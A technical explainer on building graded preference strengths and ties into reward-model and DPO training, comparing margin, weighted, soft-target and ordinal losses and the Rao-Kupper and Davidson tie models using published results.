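Raters usually grade a comparison by choosing from three or four phrases, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Developers have tried at least four ways to build these grades into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the same grades can lead to different rewards depending on the method.

### Collecting the grades

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected graded comparisons for its chat model. Each rater wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and marked the chosen one as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The two responses came from different versions of the model so that the pairs would vary. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

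*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used three grades in each direction, from "slightly better" to "much better", plus an option for pairs in which neither response was valid. It left out a middle option because the researchers wanted raters to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Raters also wrote a reason for each choice.

Three to five people graded each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades and rounded their average, so grades of 3, 2 and 2 became a 2. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three grades were more than two points apart. Another 22% had averages that rounded to zero, and they excluded those from training, which left 7,118 pairs.

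Agreement between raters, measured with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, was 0.489 for the raw grades and 0.878 after all the filtering. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises large disagreements most. The lower figure is the better guide to how well people agree about strength, because the filtering removes disagreements before the second measurement. A developer who can afford only one rater per pair can't filter this way, so their labels are comparable to the raw grades.

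"Slightly better," the weakest grade, may also be the easiest to bias. The response that raters saw second won 41.6% of the time and the first won 36.5%, and the gap was largest for this grade, at 18.5% to 14.8%. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Shuffling the order for every rater would rule out that explanation.

### Four ways to train on a grade

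Let $d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ be the model's predicted reward gap between the winner and the loser. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$. Training on this loss pushes $d$ up with strength $\sigma(-d)$, which is close to 1 when the model scores the loser far above the winner, 0.5 when the two scores are equal, and close to 0 when the winner is far ahead.

The margin loss subtracts a number $m$ from the gap, with a larger $m$ for a stronger grade:

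$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d - m), \qquad \text{push} = \sigma(m - d)$$

The push now falls to half its maximum when the gap reaches $m$, so training keeps widening the gap on pairs the model already orders correctly.

The weighted loss multiplies the plain loss by a number $w$:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -w\log\sigma(d), \qquad \text{push} = w\,\sigma(-d)$$

This has the same effect as copying the pair into the dataset $w$ times. It sets no minimum gap.

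A soft target replaces the assumption that the winner always wins with a probability $q$ that depends on the grade:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \text{push} = q - \sigma(d)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* cites work on Apple's language models for this approach and gives example targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, from the strongest grade to the weakest. For a target $q$, the push reaches zero when the gap is $\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, which is 2.9 for a target of 0.95 and 0.6 for a target of 0.65. If the gap is larger than that, the push turns negative and narrows it.

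The last method treats the grades as ordered categories, using the ordinal regression model from the previous section. Each grade covers a range of perceived gaps from a lower threshold $a$ to an upper threshold $b$:

$$L_{\text{ordered}} = -\log\big[\sigma(b - d) - \sigma(a - d)\big], \qquad \text{push} = \sigma(a - d) - \sigma(d - b)$$

Training widens the predicted gap if it is below the range and narrows it if it is above. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its formula reduces to $-\log\sigma(d - a)$, which is the margin loss with a margin of $a$. The two methods therefore differ only on the weaker grades. Suppose a rater says "slightly better", which covers gaps from 0 to 2, and the model predicts a gap of 5. The ordered loss has a push of −0.95 and narrows the gap. A margin loss cannot use the rater's judgment that the gap is small, so with $m = 1$ it has a push of +0.02 and goes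 on widening the gap very slightly.

The table gives the loss, with the push in brackets, at three predicted gaps for one pair labelled "much better" (coded as 3). The soft target is 0.95, and the top grade of the ordered loss starts at a gap of 2.

| Loss | Predicted gap −3 | Predicted gap 1 | Predicted gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.05 (0.95) | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Margin, $m = 3$ | 6.00 (1.00) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.05 (0.05) |
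| Weighted, $w = 3$ | 9.15 (2.86) | 0.94 (0.81) | 0.01 (0.01) |
| Soft target, $q = 0.95$ | 2.90 (0.90) | 0.36 (0.22) | 0.30 (−0.05) |
| Ordered categories, $a = 2$ | 5.01 (0.99) | 1.31 (0.73) | 0.02 (0.02) |

At a predicted gap of 1, the model already has the order right, but the margin loss is still 2.13 because the gap is two points short of the margin. The weighted loss is only 0.94, though its gradient is nearly as large. At a gap of −3, where the model is badly wrong, the weighted loss's gradient is almost three times as large as the margin loss's, which can't exceed 1 in magnitude, whatever the grade.

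That limit matters when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters find response $A$ slightly better and 40% find response $B$ much better. A reward model must assign the pair a single gap. If the grades count as 1 and 3, the weighted loss puts $B$ ahead by 0.69. Soft targets of 0.65 and 0.95 put $B$ ahead by 0.36, and the ordered loss, with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, puts $B$ ahead by about 0.5. The margin loss puts $A$ ahead by 0.40, almost the same as the plain loss. If the developer collected grades so that a strong minority preference could outweigh a weak majority one, the margin loss largely defeats that purpose. It can still give important pairs wider gaps than trivial ones when raters agree on the winner.

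### Meta's margins

Touvron and colleagues introduced the margin loss to language-model training in 2023 and tested two sets of margins. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0, both listed from the strongest grade to the weakest. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each helpfulness reward model gave the higher score to the response the rater had chosen.

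| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins helped slightly, raising average accuracy by half a point or less. The largest gain was 1.6 points, on the pairs with the strongest preferences. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each weekly batch for testing, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs and each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are somewhat more reliable than those standard errors imply, because all three were tested on the same pairs. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, which would make the gain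 on the strongest pairs more important than its size alone would indicate.

The row without margins may be the most informative. That model was trained without grades, yet its accuracy rises from 54.5% on the weakest grade to 79.1% on the strongest, so Meta's raters were clearly reporting something real about the size of the difference. Xu and colleagues argue against grades using a model in which the grade is unrelated to the true gap, which would make accuracy the same in every column.

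Touvron and colleagues also found that the margin loss split the scores on the test set into two groups, one high and one low, and that larger margins made the split sharper. This is probably because the margin loss keeps pushing winners' scores up and losers' scores down after the order is right. The split is bad for reinforcement learning if decent and excellent answers both land in the high group, since the model then gains little reward by turning a decent answer into an excellent one. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards, and suggest calibrating the scores as future work.

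As the chat model improved, raters were increasingly choosing between two good answers. As a result, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply from batch to batch, while the share of "significantly better" labels fell. The margin for the weakest grade is zero, so the margin loss was the same as the plain loss for a growing part of the data.

Meta dropped the margin when it trained Llama 3 in 2024 because the margin's benefit had shrunk as the dataset grew. One likely reason is that a large set of plain comparisons already shows the size of a gap by how often similar responses win, so the margins added less information.

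Meta still had raters choose from four grades, however, and trained both its reward model and its DPO stage only on pairs with one of the top two. This is a crude form of weighted loss, with a weight of 1 for the top two grades and 0 for the others. Meta also asked some raters to edit the winning response, which produced a third response that ranked above the other two.

The filter makes sense if the labels on close pairs are mostly noise. The reward model's accuracy of 54.5% on the weakest grade fits that explanation, and Touvron and colleagues report that raters also agreed less on such pairs. But the reward model may have failed to learn distinctions that raters could see. If so, the filter discards the pairs most useful for training a strong model, and discards more of them as the model improves.

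### Comparing the losses on the same labels

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the plain, margin and weighted losses. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each one on the filtered HelpSteer2-Preference data, using 1, 2 and 3 as the margins and as the weights. They also repeated the comparison starting from a model trained to predict the helpfulness scores that the same raters had given each response separately. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four categories of RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known winners.

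| Loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from the helpfulness-score model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness-score model scored 93.0, slightly above the best model trained only on comparisons. When training continued from that model, only the weighted one of the three losses improved the score, raising it to 93.7. Wang and colleagues then extended the change in weights between these two models in the same direction, which raised the score to 94.1. They conclude that scores and comparisons are about equally good if training makes full use of what the raters recorded, and that the two contain complementary information.

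The evidence for the weighted loss is weaker than the averages suggest. Compared with the plain loss, it scored 3.2 points higher on hard chat questions and 2.7 higher on safety, but 1.9 lower on reasoning. The margin loss matched the plain loss on average only because a gain of 4.1 points on safety offset drops on hard chat and reasoning. When results vary this much between categories, a difference of 1.2 points in the average could be due in large part to chance. The weighted loss did win from both starting points, which counts in its favour.

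These scores are also too dated to show how good reward models are today. The model that scored 94.1 ranked first among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024, and a score that high leaves little room for improvement on the benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because test material is known to have ended up in training sets. The comparison between losses is still useful because the data and the base model were the same.

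The differences nearly vanished when Wang and colleagues used the three losses in DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of nearly three points. The starting model scored 55.7 before DPO. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the three versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, again well within the error. Reinforcement learning with the 94.1 reward model reached 85.0 on Arena-Hard, so in this experiment switching from DPO to reinforcement learning mattered far more than how DPO used the grades.

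### Using strength in DPO

Two papers report gains from using preference strength in DPO, but in both the strength comes from scores or votes on single responses, not from raters grading how much better one response in a pair is.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put a margin into the DPO loss and call it an offset:

$$L_{\text{offset}} = -\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\ln\big(s_w - s_l\big)$$

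Here $h_\theta$ is the implied reward, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the winner and loser, and $\alpha$ scales the offset. They justify the loss by adding random noise to each implied reward. If the noise follows the distribution that produces the Bradley-Terry model, then $\sigma(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \Delta)$ is the probability that the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's by more than $\Delta$. A margin loss therefore treats each label as meaning that the difference was *at least* a certain size, so it can't learn from a rater who says the difference was small.

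Unlike Meta's margins, this offset can be negative, because it uses a logarithm. When the scores differ by one point, the offset is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When they differ by less, the offset is negative and the push is weaker than in ordinary DPO. At the start of training the implied rewards are equal, so with $\alpha = 1$ a score difference of $s$ gives a push of $s/(1+s)$, which is 0.67 for a difference of 2 and 0.09 for a difference of 0.1. Some of the benefit may therefore come from nearly ignoring close pairs, much as Meta's filter does.

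Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the scores. They ran each method at many strengths of the drift penalty and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both sentiment and drift. All of these runs used an offset when there were 5,000 training pairs, 66% did with 7,500, and all did with 10,000. In a second task, with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset cut the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model's text by almost half, while plain DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, plain DPO reduced toxicity nearly as much as the offset did.

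In both tasks a classifier supplied the strength, and Amini and colleagues treated its scores as the true reward, so these results don't show how well an offset works with noisy human grades. The summarisation experiment used human scores on a seven-point scale, and the results were less clear. GPT-4 compared summaries from the two methods on 100 prompts at each of five sampling temperatures, and preferred the offset version 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 prompts the standard error is five points, so only the 62% is clearly different from an even split.

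An offset is hard to choose because its effect depends on $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose the scores differ by three points and $\alpha = 1$. The push then falls to half its maximum when the odds of producing the winner rather than the loser have risen by a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference model. This factor is 9 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 59,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, so a developer who changes $\beta$ should tune the offset again. Amini and colleagues found that a larger $\alpha$ tended to raise the reward but also the drift.

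Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, instead use a soft target, $q = \sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the quality difference between the two responses and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor tuned on validation data. In their example, a difference of 9 on a ten-point scale gives a target of 0.95, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.7. Unlike the usual target of 1, these targets can be met with a finite reward gap, which they argue reduces overfitting.

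They tested a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on MT-bench, where GPT-4 scores answers in short conversations out of 10. When the training data came from GPT-4's ratings, plain DPO scored 7.40 and the soft target 7.53. The gap was much wider when the data came from votes on Reddit comments. Plain DPO scored 6.49, below the model's 6.84 before preference training, while the soft target scored 7.23.

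This is to be expected if many of the Reddit labels are unreliable, because a soft target limits how much any single label can change the model. But a target of 0.8 for every pair would also limit this, without using preference strength. A developer can test whether strength itself helps by comparing the graded targets with a uniform target of the same average. Net votes are also a doubtful measure of quality, because a comment that more people see has more chances to collect them.

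*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computes margins from the reward model itself, which avoids the cost of collecting them from raters. The margin is larger when the model assigns a higher probability to the text of the winning response than to the text of the losing one. Fang, Lin and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the plain loss on role-playing dialogue. This may be useful for training, but it isn't a substitute for asking raters, because the margin measures the model's confidence and can be large for a difference that people consider trivial.

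### Learning the thresholds from the data

All of these methods except the ordered loss require the developer to set a number for each grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* criticises them for this. The margin and weighted losses don't model how a rater chooses between "better" and "slightly better", so the developer has no principled way to decide whether "much better" should count for two or three times as much as "slightly better". A developer who adds or rewords a grade has to tune the numbers again.

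The paper's alternative is to learn the thresholds of the ordered loss along with the rewards. Three grades in each direction require six thresholds, which divide the possible gaps into seven ranges, with the middle range for pairs that raters find about equal. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferring $B$ mirror those for preferring $A$, which leaves three numbers to learn.

Training also needs a penalty on the size of the thresholds. If the model places every training pair in its correct range, doubling all the rewards and thresholds moves each gap further from the nearest boundary and lowers the loss. Each further doubling lowers it again, so without the penalty the rewards and thresholds grow without limit. The thresholds did keep growing when the penalty was removed in the paper's experiments.

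They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. They tested each trained model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, whose pairs differ in subtle ways or in style. Each loss therefore has 12 average scores, six per benchmark. The middle columns below show the mean for each benchmark, in percent.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Times best, out of 12 |
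|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Weighted | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft target | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Ordered, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Ordered, separate thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

The all-threshold loss also learns thresholds, but it adds a penalty for each threshold that the predicted gap is on the wrong side of, without assuming a model of how raters choose. Symmetric thresholds did best overall, although they beat the weighted loss by less than two points on either benchmark. Learning thresholds isn't enough by itself, since the version with separate thresholds did no better than the hand-set margins. The scores also vary a lot. On RewardBench, the symmetric version beat the weighted loss by 8.6 points with one model trained on HelpSteer2 and lost to it by 2.1 with another.

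These comparisons leave out the plain loss, which appears only in a separate test with one model. That model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly when trained with the plain loss and 282 when trained with the symmetric ordered loss. This large improvement is the best evidence in the paper that grades help.

The paper also reports that the average size of the errors fell by 87%, from a reward gap of 3.8 to one of 0.5. This figure is much less convincing, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps all the rewards small, while nothing keeps them small under the plain loss. Dividing every reward from the plain model by eight would shrink its errors by about as much without correcting any of them. A fair comparison would divide each model's error gaps by its typical gap on the pairs it gets right.

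A reward model with thresholds can also predict which grade a rater will give. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Among models that got thresholds only after training with the margin, weighted or soft-target loss, the best figures were 16.1% exact and 48.7% within one grade. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures for the full dataset, always guessing "about equal" would be exactly right for 22% of pairs and within one grade for 55%. If the test pairs are typical, learning thresholds during training is better than guessing, but adding them afterwards to these models is worse.

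In a final experiment, the authors moved every training label up or down by one grade at random, except where the scale ended. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed (84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels), but it fell to 75.7% when they replaced half the labels with random ones. The paper presents the first result as a sign of robustness, which is reassuring for anyone whose raters use the scale slightly differently. The result also suggests that the exact grade adds little to ranking accuracy. A one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, or the reverse, but it never changes which response wins. A scale with fewer levels might therefore do just as well on similar benchmarks.

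The paper gives the formula for using the ordered loss in DPO, with the implied reward in place of $r$, but doesn't test it.

### Signs of trouble

A developer who trains on grades should also train a reward model on the same pairs with the plain loss, and compare the two on held-out data. Accuracy is more useful when reported separately for each grade. In both models, it should rise with the strength of the preference. If the plain model is equally accurate at every grade, the grades probably don't reflect the size of the difference, and changing the loss won't help.

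The average can also hide lower accuracy on close pairs. Meta's large margins gave the highest accuracy on the three stronger preference grades but the lowest on the weakest grade, which becomes more common as a model improves. Testing on close pairs requires several raters per pair, because a single label may be little better than chance.

The distribution of each model's scores is worth plotting. If the scores form two clumps where the plain model's form one, the reward may no longer separate good responses from excellent ones. The range also matters, because tripling every reward has the same effect on the reinforcement-learning objective as cutting the drift penalty to a third. The best model of Wang and colleagues, for example, gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A loss that only stretches the scores can therefore look better or worse than the plain loss for reasons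 unrelated to the grades. Rescaling both models' scores to the same standard deviation before reinforcement learning removes most of this problem.

A developer can also check whether the grades help by training another reward model with the same winners but with the grades randomly reassigned among the pairs. If this model is as accurate as the one trained on the real grades, any improvement over the plain loss came from the change in the formula, and the developer could have had it without asking raters how much better the winner was.

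## Deciding what to do with ties

As a model improves, raters more often face two responses of similar quality, and developers have to decide what to do when a rater answers "about equal". They can forbid that answer, discard the pair, count it as half a win for each response, or give ties their own probability in the loss. The best choice depends partly on why the rater called a tie.

A rater may call a tie because the two responses are equally good. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's public dialogue data, in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. In other ties, the responses have different strengths that offset each other, as when one is more accurate and the other is much clearer. A rater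 may also be unable to tell which response is better. For example, a layperson comparing two drug doses may see no difference even though one dose is dangerous.

A reward gap near zero is right for equally good responses and defensible for responses whose strengths offset each other, but it would be a serious mistake for the drug doses. Rating forms often don't separate these cases. The weakest grade in Meta's Llama 2 data, "negligibly better / unsure", covers both responses that are about equally good and pairs where the rater doesn't know which is better.

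### Forbidding, discarding or splitting ties

The main reason to forbid ties, as HelpSteer2-Preference does, is to stop raters from avoiding a decision. A forced choice can also capture some of the information that a tie would discard when a rater has only a faint impression, such as a hunch that favours the better response 60% of the time. But raters with no impression at all have to guess, and nobody can later tell which labels were guesses.

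Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that annotation guidelines typically excluded ties and that no substantial preference dataset included them. Most experiments on ties therefore use artificial ties.

Developers who discard close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3, avoid training on guesses but lose the evidence that a difference is small. Suppose 100 raters compare two responses. Ninety call a tie, nine prefer $A$ and one prefers $B$. If the ties are discarded, $A$ wins nine of the ten remaining comparisons, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 2.2, although 90 of the 100 raters saw no difference. The statisticians Rao and Kupper complained in 1967 that models without ties waste "the information contained in the no-preference class".

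Counting each tie as half a win keeps that information. In the example, $A$ gets 54 points out of 100, and the gap is only 0.16. For a tied pair with predicted gap $d$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{half}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \text{push} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \sigma(d)$$

Counting a tie as half a win for each response gives a soft target of 0.5. This pulls the two responses' scores together when they differ and has no effect when they are equal. Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the same rule in earlier work on ranking chatbots. According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, counting half-wins violates the model's assumption that every comparison ends in a win or a loss, but it can work well for estimating strengths rather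 than probabilities.

### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper's own model starts from the limits of perception. It is the ordinal regression model from earlier with only three categories. The rater picks $A$ if the perceived gap is above a threshold $\alpha$, picks $B$ if it is below $-\alpha$, and otherwise calls a tie. This gives

$$P(A) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

and the tie takes the remaining probability, which simplifies to

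$$P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha), \qquad \nu = e^{\alpha}$$

Two equal responses tie with probability $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$. If they tie half the time, $\nu = 3$ and the threshold is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

The loss for a win is $-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)$, a margin loss with the same margin for every pair. Unlike a margin loss, which can only widen a gap, the tie term can also narrow one.

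Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a rule about choice. Under Bradley-Terry, $A$ beats $B$ $e^d$ times as often as $B$ beats $A$. Davidson wanted that ratio to survive when ties are possible, and Rao and Kupper's model doesn't preserve it. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. With $\nu_D$ setting how common ties are, the two requirements are

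$$P(A) = e^{d}P(B), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu_D\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)} = 2\nu_D\,e^{-d/2}P(A)$$

The three probabilities must add up to one, so

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu_D\,e^{-d/2}}$$

When $\nu_D = 1$, equally good responses tie half the time. The model then gives the same probabilities as a rater who makes two independent Bradley-Terry judgments, each at half the true gap, and calls a tie when the two judgments differ.

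With equal responses tying half the time in both tie models, a reward gap of 2 gives these probabilities:

| Model | $A$ wins | Tie | $B$ wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.88 | none | 0.12 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Davidson | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

As the gap grows, the probability of a tie falls much faster under Rao-Kupper than under Davidson. At a gap of 5, Rao-Kupper predicts a tie 2% of the time and Davidson 14%. A developer with several judgments per pair can therefore test which model fits better by measuring how quickly ties become less frequent as the winner becomes clearer.

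The Rao-Kupper model suits raters who can't perceive small differences. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) applies it to judges who compared levels of honour-based abuse between city wards and sometimes couldn't tell two wards apart. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses it with AI judges to turn a tournament between a model's moral arguments, in which ties are possible, into a training reward.

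### What each choice does to the estimated gap

Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out what happens when the true model is Rao-Kupper but the form forbids ties, and raters who would have called a tie choose at random. Even with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model then learns the gap

$$\hat d = d + \ln\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}$$

The added term always shrinks the gap, by at most $\ln\big((1+\nu^2)/2\nu\big)$. With $\nu = 3$, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.61, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. Counting a tie as half a win for each response shrinks the gap by the same amount, because picking the winner of a tie at random also gives each response half a win on average.

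The shrinkage disappears if forced raters follow their faint impression of which response is better instead of choosing at random. They then pick $A$ whenever the perceived gap is above zero, which happens with probability $\sigma(d)$, as Bradley-Terry assumes.

The table below compares the options for a Rao-Kupper rater with $\nu = 3$. Information is measured per judgment, counting discarded ones, for a developer who knows $\nu$ and corrects any distortion in the gap.

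| What happens to ties | Bradley-Terry estimate of a true gap of 2 | Information at gap 0 | Information at gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, and raters follow a faint impression | 2.00 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| Forbidden, and raters guess | 1.61 | 0.141 | 0.110 |
| Discarded | 2.80 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| Counted as half a win | 1.61 | 0.281 | 0.198 |
| Modelled with Rao-Kupper | 2.00 (Rao-Kupper estimate) | 0.281 | 0.208 |

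Discarding ties exaggerates the gap. At a gap of 2, it also loses about 70% of the information that a full model would extract, while half-win labels lose only about 5%. Half-win labels get the scale of the rewards wrong, but a developer can partly offset this by tuning the drift penalty. If Davidson's model with $\nu_D = 1$ is the true one, half-win labels shrink every gap to exactly half its size, so rescaling fully corrects the error. In that case, discarding ties causes no distortion, because Davidson's model preserves the ratio of wins to losses.

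Liu, Ge and Zhu also proposed a correction for datasets that lack ties. With $\nu = 5$, the best of three settings, it raised the accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model on held-out comparisons from 53.3% to 60.4%. Two AI judges also compared a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction to one trained with ordinary DPO. They preferred the corrected model's answers in 56% and 54% of the cases where they named a winner.

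These gains are weak evidence for the theory, because the published algorithm appears to correct in the wrong direction. It enlarges the model's predicted gap before putting it into the loss, so a smaller gap fits the same labels. In the example above, the learned gap would fall from 1.61 to about 1.28 instead of rising to 2. The benefit may come from training less hard on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

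### Training DPO on ties

Chen and colleagues put both tie models into DPO by replacing $d$ with the difference in implied reward. They built their own tied pairs. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. They used the best and worst as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English.

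For summarization, they first trained a DPO model on all available comparisons of Reddit summaries. Then, for each prompt, they treated the pair with the smallest gap in the model's implied rewards as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the data.

Each tied pair still had a nominal winner, so the researchers could add it to ordinary DPO training as if it were a clear preference. Doing so kept the trained model closer to the reference model, but it lowered performance on all three tasks at nearly every level of drift from that model. The two tie-aware versions, trained on the same clear and tied pairs, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and with less drift.

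In one summarization test, a reward model compared each system's summaries with 256 human-written ones:

| Training | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, with ties as wins | 58.6% |
| Ordinary DPO, with the winner and loser of each tie swapped | 60.9% |
| DPO with Rao-Kupper | 68.0% |
| DPO with Davidson | 68.8% |

Swapping the labels on the tied pairs made little difference, which suggests they were close to ties. Each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so the advantage of the tie-aware versions is fairly clear, but it is unclear which of the two is better.

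Chen and colleagues give a relation between preference probability and odds for an ideal DPO model, which explains why ties keep the trained model near the reference model. A tie, treated as a 50% preference, multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by one, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the trained model should keep those odds. The effect was strongest in translation, where half the pairs were ties.

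Ordinary DPO can approach this result only through contradictory labels, while the tie-aware losses pull the gap toward zero directly. Suppose the implied reward puts the nominal winner of a tied pair ahead by 2. Ordinary DPO would widen the gap, with a push of +0.12. Three alternatives would narrow it: Davidson with a push of −0.23, half-win labels (which Chen and colleagues didn't test) with −0.38, and Rao-Kupper with −0.67.

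The effect carried over to new translations. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs produced near-certain preferences between near-identical translations. With $\beta = 0.1$, its reward gaps on held-out ties had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for Rao-Kupper and 2.0 for Davidson. Chen and colleagues also used the Rao-Kupper formula to classify held-out pairs as clear or tied. The model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. The Rao-Kupper model correctly classified more of the ties (72%) but fewer of the clear pairs (75%).

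Less drift is also useful in practice, because several models that moved far from the reference produced long, repetitive translations that BLEURT didn't penalise. On the Chinese task, only ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs did this, at the weakest drift penalty. But some tie-aware models did it too on the French task, so training with ties doesn't remove the need for a drift penalty.

None of these ties came from people, and a tie between two BLEURT scores doesn't reflect a rater's reluctance to choose or lack of knowledge. Liu, Ge and Zhu ran a similar experiment with ties labelled by AI models, and found that such labels can vary widely between models. Given the same question about more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. The advantage of tie-aware DPO grew with the share of ties in the training data, but human raters might use a very different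 threshold for calling a tie.

### Creating ties on purpose

If developers know that two responses are equally good, they can use the pair to teach a model what to ignore. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a winning response and change a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the number of emojis. They then train on the original and the altered copy as a tie, labeling one of them the winner at random. If responses with more emojis usually win in the training data, the model will learn to favor emojis, and these ties can address that problem where more comparisons of the same kind can't.

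The half-win push is zero when the model already scores both versions equally and grows with the gap between their scores, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties on which an initial DPO model shows the largest gap. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the responses, this is the best selection rule on average among those that use only the gaps.

They tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by reversing the misleading pattern at test time, so that a model relying on the pattern would fail. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on a hotel-recommendation task and 68.4% on the emoji task. With 500 ties chosen at random, it was 74.6% and 59.3%. The method requires an alteration that leaves quality unchanged. This is easy for emojis but much harder for a confident tone, since confidence is sometimes justified.

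### Ties that hide a trade-off

When two outputs have different strengths that balance out, a single tie label omits the differences the rater saw. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected separate scores, from 1 to 4, for how well each edited image followed the instruction and for its visual quality. If two images tied overall but each won on one dimension, *EditReward* put the pair into the training set twice, with opposite winners.

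Duplicating a tied pair with opposite labels probably recovers less information than it seems to. In a plain Bradley-Terry loss, the two labels are equivalent to a single label of half a win for each image, counted twice. EditReward has a separate output for each dimension, but as described, its ranking loss combines them before comparing the images, so the model can't learn from either copy which image won on which dimension. The loss also includes an estimate of uncertainty, which the contradictory labels may help to train. Training each output on the raters' scores for its dimension would use their information more directly.

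The results don't establish whether splitting ties helps, because the data also grew from 130,000 to 200,000 pairs. Scores rose by 1.7, 2.0 and 3.7 points on three public benchmarks and fell by 1.0 on the team's own benchmark. The extra data could account for all of the gains.

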